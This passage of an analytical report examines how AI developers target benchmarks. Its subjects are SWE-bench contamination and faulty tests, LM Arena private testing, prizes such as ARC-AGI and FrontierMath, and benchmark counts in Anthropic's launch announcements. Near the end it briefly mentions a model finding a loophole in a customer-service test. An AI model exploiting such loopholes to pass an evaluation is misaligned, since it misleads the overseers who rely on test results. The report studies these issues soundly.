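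Some of these tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI therefore had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. This version became a standard part of model announcements, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports.

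The benchmark's method for building tasks can also produce training tasks, and SWE-rebench automates it to generate thousands of similar ones. Branford and Kraft object that training examples chosen to resemble a benchmark have effects similar to memorisation. That seems too strong when the training tasks contain different faults from those in the benchmark. A model that has repaired thousands of other Python projects may have learned habits that suit the benchmark, but it still has to find each new fault itself.

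After large early gains, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test looked for a function named `get_annotation`, although the description never mentioned that name.
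- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered two more that programmers had repaired at the same time.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that models often failed, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could solve those from the description alone, an honest score could not exceed about 84%. The best models were already within a few points of that limit.

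Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which later version of the software had introduced the parameter. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Memory doesn't necessarily explain that gain, however, because earlier models may have solved many of the same tasks.

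OpenAI also had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number.

OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real programming, and it stopped reporting the scores. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that all three models it tested had seen some of the answers. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. The exposure isn't evidence of deliberate cheating, because the answers are repairs to public software projects, and a developer that collects code from the web could easily include them by accident.

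### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI built it from public and private projects, and its 731 public tasks cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python. In OpenAI's checks, models showed fewer signs of having seen the answers, and none could reproduce a complete repair word for word.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Practice on SWE-bench may have helped, since the new tasks, though longer, had much the same format. Coding agents were also improving generally, so it's impossible to tell from the speed of the rise how much of it came from targeting.

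In July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and after a closer look AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249, or 34.1%. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

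The best model's score of 80.3% corresponds to about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the first count and 482 by the second. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second.

Some faults make a task easier, such as tests that check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. A model may also guess an unstated requirement or find the answer. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

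Faulty tasks can also distort comparisons between domains. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, but in 38.4% of professional tasks and 41.5% of medical ones. If most of these faults make correct answers fail, scores in medicine will level off much earlier than scores in mathematics, even if models improve equally in both. Some of the apparent difficulty of medical and professional work may therefore come from faulty tests.

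The audit's error rate limits the precision of this comparison. Wang and colleagues tested the agent on 21 faults that the maintainers of another coding benchmark had fixed, and it found 14. The agent may also be more likely to flag a task whose answer requires judgement.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers can also target leaderboards based on people's preferences, even though these have no fixed set of questions to memorise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied one such leaderboard, LM Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), using data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the leaderboard.

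"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena shortly before the release of Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images. A developer could test many versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the others' scores unpublished.

A developer that can choose which version's score to publish has an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this point in the operators' defence, but a developer can still benefit from chance differences by publishing only the higher score.

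A simple model separates the luck from the real gain. Suppose a developer tests N versions whose true strengths have a standard deviation of σ_t, and the limited number of votes adds a random error with a standard deviation of σ_e. If both follow a normal distribution, the best measured score exceeds the average true strength by about

c_N × √(σ_t² + σ_e²)

where c_N is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. With 27 identical versions and a random error of 10 points, the advantage is about 20 points, all of it luck. If the versions' true strengths also vary by 20 points, it grows to about 45. New votes after the release remove the lucky part. The share that remains is σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²), which is 80% in this example, or about 36 points.

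The estimated advantage depends heavily on how much the versions differ. Singh and colleagues report a simulated advantage of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

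Only the part of an advantage from private testing that came from luck can fall to zero. LMArena regards any lasting gain as a real improvement, because private tests help developers find their best model. That is true for users who want what the Arena's voters want, but a developer that picks the voters' favourite from 27 versions may pass over one that would serve other users better.

LMArena also denies favouring large developers. It says any developer may test as many versions as its systems can handle, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. Willison complained that its first reply avoided the problem of developers choosing their best score. LMArena has since said it will mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer tested more than 10 versions at once.

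Developers can also train on the prompts that the Arena's users write. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. Training on past prompts can prepare a model for later ones, because some recur: 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

To measure the possible benefit, they trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of a small Llama model.

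| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena, but one multiple-choice test can't establish that. The training might also have made the model better at open-ended requests outside the Arena, which MMLU doesn't measure.

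LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that its results correlate 98.6% with the Arena's own rankings. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which could have learned to give answers that the AI judge rates more highly than people do.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced that one of its models, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the Arena, enough for second place. Meta acknowledged in the announcement, quoted by Willison, that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". That version gave longer answers than the standard one, with more formatting and emoticons. When the Arena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version fell to fifth. The standard version, which people could download, ranked 32nd.

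In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and promised to update its own policies. Meta denied training on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account is compatible with Meta's denial, because choosing a different model for each test doesn't require seeing the questions.

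The standard version's Arena rank of 32 is weak evidence that Maverick lacked skill. The model placed 15th of the 101 then on Epoch AI's general index, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, and the Arena ranking also oddly placed the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the two versions of Maverick is stronger evidence that a developer can gain many places by tuning the style of a model's answers, though in this case the people who downloaded the model got none of the gain.

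### The case for training toward a benchmark

Targeting a benchmark can also be a sensible way to build a useful skill. Programmers want a tool that can take a fault report, find the cause and fix it without breaking anything else. SWE-bench tests this skill with tasks that a program can grade. A developer that then trains a model on thousands of other faults is building the skill that programmers want.

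Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that modern AI has advanced mainly through experiments and performance on benchmarks, with theory lagging behind. Developers would find it harder to tell which of their experiments had worked without a shared test.

Some of the skill also carries over to similar tasks. Burnham is confident that models which did well on GPQA's hardest questions can answer other questions of the same kind. He doesn't claim they can do a scientist's work, which involves much more than answering questions.

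Optimizing for a benchmark is easiest to defend when the benchmark resembles real work, the grader accepts every correct answer and the training tasks are more varied than the test. SWE-bench resembles real work fairly well, but its tests often reject some correct answers. A model trained with tests that are too narrow may learn to guess which answers a particular grader accepts, which doesn't help customers.

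Even honest targeting of a coding benchmark uses staff and computing power that could have gone to improving legal work. Branford and Kraft argue that competition over benchmarks narrows the research that developers pursue. The loss to other work is small if the benchmark covers what customers need most, as SWE-bench partly does, but larger if developers favour a domain mainly because it has a well-known leaderboard.

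### Whether a benchmark caused progress

Fast progress after a benchmark's release doesn't prove that the benchmark caused it. Benchmark makers usually choose tasks that models are likely to master soon, so scores would rise even if every developer ignored the benchmark.

SWE-bench offers a possible test because it covers only Python. If it caused progress, models should have improved faster at Python repairs than at repairs in a language such as Go, at least until SWE-Bench Pro added Go. Researchers could run old and new models on private sets of comparable faults in both languages and calculate

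effect = (Python after − Python before) − (Go after − Go before)

If scores on private tasks rose from 20% to 60% in Python and from 20% to 45% in Go, the estimated effect of the benchmark would be 15 percentage points. The tasks must be private because scores on the benchmark itself would include gains from memorised answers. The estimate would be too low if practice in Python also improved Go, and too high if developers worked more on Python for other reasons, such as customer demand.

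Developers' own records would help with that last problem. A benchmark probably influenced a developer's effort if the developer ordered many training tasks similar to the benchmark's soon after rivals began to report scores, and had no earlier plans to do so. Training two copies of a model, one with those tasks and one without, would then show how much the tasks improved performance on other work.

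Models can improve at a type of task before there is a public benchmark for it. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI helped develop, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and behaviour, without seeing the code. Models mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was published, so MirrorCode can't have caused that progress, although older coding benchmarks may have contributed to it.

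## Prizes and prestige milestones

Few customers would pay for the answer to an olympiad problem or a puzzle made of coloured squares, yet AI developers compete to be first to solve both, partly for publicity. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it quoted Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks. Kamradt called Astra the best model his organisation had ever tested. A gold medal may also impress investors and job applicants who have no easy way to compare developers, although the size of that benefit is unknown.

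A developer can also use a hard puzzle to publicly test a method it wants to use elsewhere. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its latest benchmark, OpenAI's o1 and o3 first showed on the foundation's puzzles that models trained to reason in steps could adapt to unfamiliar tasks. The paper credits the same advance with the commercial success of coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The foundation has an interest in this account, but a developer that hopes to sell coding tools could reasonably try out a new training method on puzzles first.

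### Prizes for farm machinery

Economists use the term "inducement prize" for a reward announced in advance for solving a problem. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. The Society announced its prizes a year ahead, and its engineers then tested the entries, for example by running harvesting machines on a working farm. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools over the century and won 1,986 awards.

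The average cash prize was about a third of the price of one machine, so it can't have covered development costs. Winners also gained a mark of approval they could use in advertising.

Prizes and inventions might have gone together because the Society offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy. Similarly, AI developers may choose to work in domains that are already improving quickly. Between 1856 and 1872, however, the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. Because the timing of a prize in those years didn't depend on how fast a field was advancing, its effect is much easier to isolate.

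During the rotation, an additional gold medal led to about 144% more entries in its category and 12% to 16% more patents. Doubling the prize money increased patents by less than 1%. Brunt and colleagues also found that an additional gold medal led to 23% more patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a sign that the inventions were valuable.

These estimates are based on few medals, since the Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years the data cover. It sometimes announced cash alongside them, and some of the effects became statistically uncertain once Brunt and colleagues controlled for the money. Over the full century, they found no reliable effect on patents.

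A prize may also just move inventors from one field to another. Brunt and colleagues followed inventors who appeared repeatedly and found no sign that prizes made them change fields. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the prizes which machines farmers wanted. The 2011 paper concludes that redirected effort can't explain the increase in patents, but the abstract of the published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), allows that it explains part of the increase. Redirection is probably a larger concern in AI, because a developer has limited chips and researchers.

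*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, is less favourable to prizes. Inventors with commercially valuable work typically patented it and ignored the prizes. The rules may explain some of the difference, because the Royal Society of Arts at first refused prizes to patented inventions, while the agricultural society let inventors have both a prize and a patent.

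Modern contests also attract far more spending than the prize money would justify. Brunt and colleagues note that 26 teams together spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million X-Prize for suborbital spaceflight.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six problems, most requiring a proof. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

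A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that read the Olympiad problems in ordinary language, solved five of the six within the contest's time limit and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers.

Both companies presented these as general models rather than mathematics systems. But Google DeepMind also said it had trained its model on additional theorem-proving data and given it a selection of good solutions to other problems, along with general advice on approaching Olympiad questions. A general method and special preparation therefore both contributed, but the company's announcement does not show how much each one helped.

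Models available to customers at the time did much worse. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, ran several on the same six problems. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 31% of the points, too few for a bronze medal. Special preparation may explain some of the gap, but the unreleased models may also have been better in general or had more computing power per problem.

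Other contests give some support to the general explanation. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) note in *ARC Prize 2025* that reasoning models also achieved a perfect result in the 2025 ICPC, a university programming contest. But programming contests are also prestigious, and their answers are just as easy to check.

### FrontierMath and open problems

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to commission from mathematicians. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch AI held back.

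Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal invalidates the idea of evaluation. It at least makes OpenAI's own figures harder to trust. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the version released in April 2025. That version was a different model and may have used less computing power, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers.

Competitors' results are better evidence that access wasn't decisive. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the record on FrontierMath, with 19% on Tier 4, the hardest part, although Google hadn't funded the benchmark.

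Scores on Tier 4 then rose quickly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at the July 2025 launch was about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The correction explains little of this increase. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to solve as written, a score of 5% on the full set would correspond to only about 9% on the solvable ones.

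Developers worked hard on mathematics in this period, partly because its answers are easy to check. But that effort covered the whole domain, and a developer could have made it without looking at Tier 4. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham recalled that some supposedly hard mathematics tests became saturated at once when reasoning models first appeared. A single change in training method had saturated several benchmarks together, which would be surprising if the gains came from separate work on each.

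Unsolved problems are purer prestige milestones, because they have no known answer for a model to memorise. The ones used in benchmarks are also an unusual selection. Contributors to another Epoch AI benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, each write a program to check solutions to their own problem. Burnham, who reviews the submissions, said that the bottleneck is finding interesting unsolved problems whose solutions a program can verify.

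Epoch AI also assembled 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved 2 of them on a fixed budget, while an attempt that used more than $220,000 worth of computing reportedly solved only 5 of the 68, at more than $44,000 per solved problem. Hardly any customer would pay that much for one of these solutions, so the number of problems AI solves depends partly on how much someone will spend for the achievement itself.

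### The ARC Prize

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that most people can solve and AI models initially could not. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. A 2020 contest offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams, the best of which solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search. In 2024 the prizes totalled more than $1 million and attracted 1,430 teams, the best of which scored 53.5%.

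The prize money had grown fiftyfold and the number of teams by 57%. Brunt and colleagues estimated that, over the whole century, each doubling of the money brought 7% more entries, which would predict an increase of about 48%. The match is probably a coincidence, since interest in AI grew enormously over those four years, but the money evidently had no dramatic effect on entry.

ARC Prize's 2026 contest offers $2 million in total. *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* promises $700,000 to the first entrant that scores 100% on version 3 of the ARC-AGI benchmark, and carries the sum over to the next year if nobody does. *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on version 2. Entrants must publish their methods to win money, and version 3 entries must run without internet access, so a company can't enter a model that runs only on its own servers.

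Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in 2025. Like the inventors who ignored the Royal Society of Arts' prizes, these companies can earn more from the market than from a contest, but a high score brings them publicity.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, best contest entry | About 20% (2020) | 53.5% (2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2, best contest entry | None | 24.0% (2025) |
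| ARC-AGI-2, leading AI systems | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness with the provider's own context management | None | 99.9% (September 2026) |

### Training and tuning for ARC-AGI-2

Outside groups worked extensively on version 2. The company Poetiq built software that made Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly, which raised the score from 31% to 54% without changing the model. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per task, compared with $0.20 for the best contest entry.

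*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes another system that its designer tuned on the public puzzles. It scored 76.1% on those and 72.9% on hidden ones, so it had learned more than how to solve the public ones. It also scored 94.5% on hidden puzzles from version 1 of the benchmark, which the paper calls a fully blind test. That description is too strong, because the two versions have the same format and, according to Chollet and colleagues, the public training tasks for version 2 include 400 from version 1.

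AI developers may also have trained for the puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how they could have done it. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the rules that a hidden test might use.

Chollet and colleagues found a sign of such exposure when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. They gave the model grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or saying that the numbers stood for colours. In its reasoning, the model still described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The researchers concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but couldn't tell whether Google had included it on purpose or how much it had helped.

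### Two scores for ARC-AGI-3

The foundation designed version 3 to make this kind of training less useful. Each task is a small game without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are private, harder and built largely on different mechanics. The official leaderboard also excludes systems specially prepared for the games, as far as the foundation can tell.

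Each level that a model finishes earns a score of

(actions a person needs / actions the AI needs)²

up to a limit. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

The foundation stops an attempt after five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level right at that limit would score about 4%. The best score at release was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, so the model must have failed to finish most levels. The formula also makes later progress look faster, because a model can quadruple its score on a level by halving its actions.

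ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a second one in September. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its models.

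The harness had a larger effect than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, well above its best result on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. On that same harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

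OpenAI had paid close attention to this benchmark. In July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which says that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled the company because the model had solved a longstanding mathematics problem and completed a Pokémon game. When OpenAI used its own harness, which retained the model's reasoning, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

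This work was aimed at a benchmark score, but the two settings should help with any long task in which a model would otherwise forget what it had worked out. In the foundation's own experiments, a narrower harness, which researchers had designed around three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but left it at 0% on yet another. Astra scored close to 100% across all the games in the semi-private set, so its score is unlikely to come from a few tricks for particular games.

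Training on similar games remains possible. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games with OpenAI models released after those games came out, but warns that the models may have recognised the games. Astra's headline scores come from private games, where this is less of a concern. But the foundation can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so its rule against special preparation is hard to enforce.

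OpenAI also claims leading results for Astra in computer use, software engineering and science. If those claims are correct, a broad improvement probably explains much of the ARC-AGI-3 result, and targeted work may have added to it. ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but does not claim that it has reached human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

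### Comparison with less prestigious tests

If prestige attracts effort and effort drives progress, models should improve faster on famous tests than on similar obscure ones. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the failure rate fell from about 95% to 2.4% in 14 months, halving every 2.6 months on average. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 97% to 7.5%, also in 14 months, halving every 3.8 months on average. In the survey of ordinary work tasks by Mertens and colleagues, which offered no prizes and little publicity, the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

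The tests differ in much more than prestige. A program can check the answers to the mathematics problems and the puzzles. People judged the answers in the survey, and a demanding judge may reject work that even a better model couldn't easily improve. Benchmark makers also tend to choose tasks that models are about to master. Prestige could explain much of the difference in speed or very little of it.

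The science test GPQA is a closer comparison because it has exact answers but no prize, although developers report their scores on it. According to Burnham, GPQA scores jumped when o1 appeared, but the test did not saturate immediately, as some mathematics tests did. The jump in both subjects suggests that better reasoning helped wherever questions had definite answers. Mathematics may have gained more because developers worked harder on it, or because science also requires facts that reasoning alone cannot supply.

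## Launch announcements as a record of priorities

When developers release a model, they announce its scores on selected benchmarks. They can run far more tests than they have room to feature, so their choice may indicate what they have been working on. The announcements are dated and free to read, which makes them easier to study than developers' spending. They are also advertisements, and a developer may feature a test for reasons unrelated to how much work it put into that area.

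### From announcements to data

A launch usually comes with a short announcement and a much longer technical report, often called a system card or model card. The announcement's headline table compares the new model with its rivals on a few benchmarks. The technical report covers many more, including some that few customers will look up. A researcher should count the benchmarks in each document separately, because otherwise a developer that merely starts writing longer reports will seem to have changed its priorities.

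To turn headline tables into data, a researcher treats each benchmark as one row, assigns it to a domain and calculates

share of a domain = rows in that domain / all rows in the table

A domain's share of the table can fall even when the developer drops no tests. If 2 of 8 rows cover programming and the developer adds 8 rows on other subjects, programming falls from 25% to 12.5%. It therefore helps to record which tests enter and leave the table. When a harder test replaces an old one in the same domain, the developer is probably still interested in that domain. If a test is removed and not replaced, that is better evidence of lost interest than a falling share.

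Assigning rows to domains takes judgement, because a benchmark's name can mislead. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Rankings on knowledge, reasoning and comprehension tests were about as similar between these categories as within them. Counting "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests separately may therefore reflect their labels more than the skills they measure. Sorting tests by what the model has to do, such as repair software, answer exam questions or operate a browser, is safer. The study covered only tasks with a single question and answer, so it doesn't show whether models would rank differently across these kinds of work.

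### Existing counts

For their audit of faulty benchmark tasks, Wang and colleagues needed a list of tests that developers take seriously. They started with the headline tables of five releases from early 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and models from the Chinese developers Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. They merged different names for the same test and counted all years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, as one benchmark. They then kept the tests that appeared in at least two of the five releases and manually removed those outside the audit's scope.

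The two-report rule filters out tests that suit only one company's marketing, but it also hides what is distinctive about a company. For example, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* that the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen and Krutrim all test their models on Indian languages, mostly with different benchmarks. In a sample with one report from each, MILU could stay in the count because both Sarvam AI and BharatGen have used it. IndiVibe and BharatBench would be dropped because only one of the three has used each. The count would miss much of the effort in a domain that has no common benchmark.

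Wang and colleagues' assumption that developers choose their tests independently is doubtful, since a developer may display a score mainly because its rivals do. Their full list of 168 benchmarks, of which 37 involve images and 24 are for coding, doesn't show developers' priorities either. It combines the tests from launches with benchmarks from a 2025 academic conference, whether or not any developer had displayed them.

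Desai and colleagues recorded which of their 56 benchmarks appeared in commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. The general-knowledge test MMLU appeared in seven of the ten releases since August 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This record can't show how much attention programming received, because the 56 benchmarks include no multi-step tests such as SWE-bench.

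By August 2026 the leading developers seemed to have abandoned MMLU. Agarwal and Jain searched technical reports, system cards and leaderboards as well as comparison tables, and found no published scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max on either MMLU or MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Their tables cover 30 benchmarks outside Indian languages. At least one of the four leading models had a score on 23 of them, while Indian models had scores on nine. Four of those nine had no scores for any of the leading models: MMLU, MATH-500 and two basic programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Sarvam AI's largest model scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it scored 11.2%, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5.

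The two papers' findings on MMLU may be consistent, because they cover releases from different dates and developers could have dropped the test in the spring of 2026. The papers may also differ in how they name tests. An Anthropic system card lists MMMLU, which consists of MMLU questions in many languages. A researcher who counts MMMLU as MMLU will record that the test is still in use, while one who counts them separately will record that developers dropped it.

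### A count of Anthropic's launches

The following table, compiled for this report, shows how many benchmarks from each domain Anthropic featured in four launches. Each named test, including Anthropic's internal tests, counts once, under one domain based on its task.

The list of tests for Claude 3 comes from Synthedia's *Anthropic Says it Just Dethroned GPT-4*, and the list for Claude 4 comes from BestHub's *Claude 4 and Claude Code Released*, a less reliable secondary source. The list for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's announcement. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests that Anthropic highlighted for Claude Fable 5.

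| Domain | Claude 3, March 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 4, May 2025 | Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, science questions and general reasoning | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Programming | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Customer service with software tools | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Questions about images | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
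| Biology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Programming's share | 10% | 50% | 29% | 50% |

Most of the rise in programming's share between March and June 2024, from 10% to 50%, comes from a change in the type of list. The Claude 3 and Claude 4 lists are fairly broad comparisons, while the other two are shorter and contain only the results that Anthropic chose to highlight. Programming rose from one test in ten in the first broad list to two in seven in the second, and made up half the tests in both shorter lists. A single test can also change these shares considerably. Without Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line, programming's share for Claude 4 would fall from 29% to 17%.

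The kind of test changed more clearly. The only programming benchmark in the Claude 3 announcement was HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short, self-contained functions. By 2026 Anthropic highlighted SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which require a model to work inside an existing project or computer system. Tests of cybersecurity and biology had replaced those of general knowledge and school mathematics.

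A developer may already have been reporting a benchmark that looks new on its launch list. MMMU, a test with questions about images, is on the Claude 4 list but not on the Claude 3 list. However, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* mentions it in its abstract, so Anthropic had been reporting it since 2024.

The order in which Anthropic mentions domains is easier to compare across launches, and coding moved from last place in mid-2024 to first by November 2025. In March 2024 the company claimed a new standard in "reasoning, math, and coding". That June it listed science reasoning, then general knowledge, then coding. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, calls that model the best in the world for "coding, agents, and computer use". *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, begins its performance claims with coding and office-type knowledge work.

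By November 2025, however, Claude Code was already a large business, so the new order may reflect what customers were buying as much as what Anthropic's researchers were working on. If Anthropic focused its training on coding before most of its revenue arrived, as Daily Sabah reported, that priority appeared late in the announcements. The count also covers only Anthropic. The same tables from OpenAI and Google would show whether coding moved up across the industry or mainly at Anthropic.

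The long reports differ from the launch announcements. The system card that lists MMMLU seems to belong to Opus 4.5, since it and the announcement both discuss a loophole the model found in a customer-service test. Of the first 18 benchmarks in its contents, two cover programming, if the three versions of SWE-bench count as one, and six cover agents that browse, use tools, operate a computer or run a simulated business. Anthropic may have needed more tests for agents because those tasks have less in common, so the counts don't show that it cared three times as much about them as about coding.

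### Why developers drop and add tests

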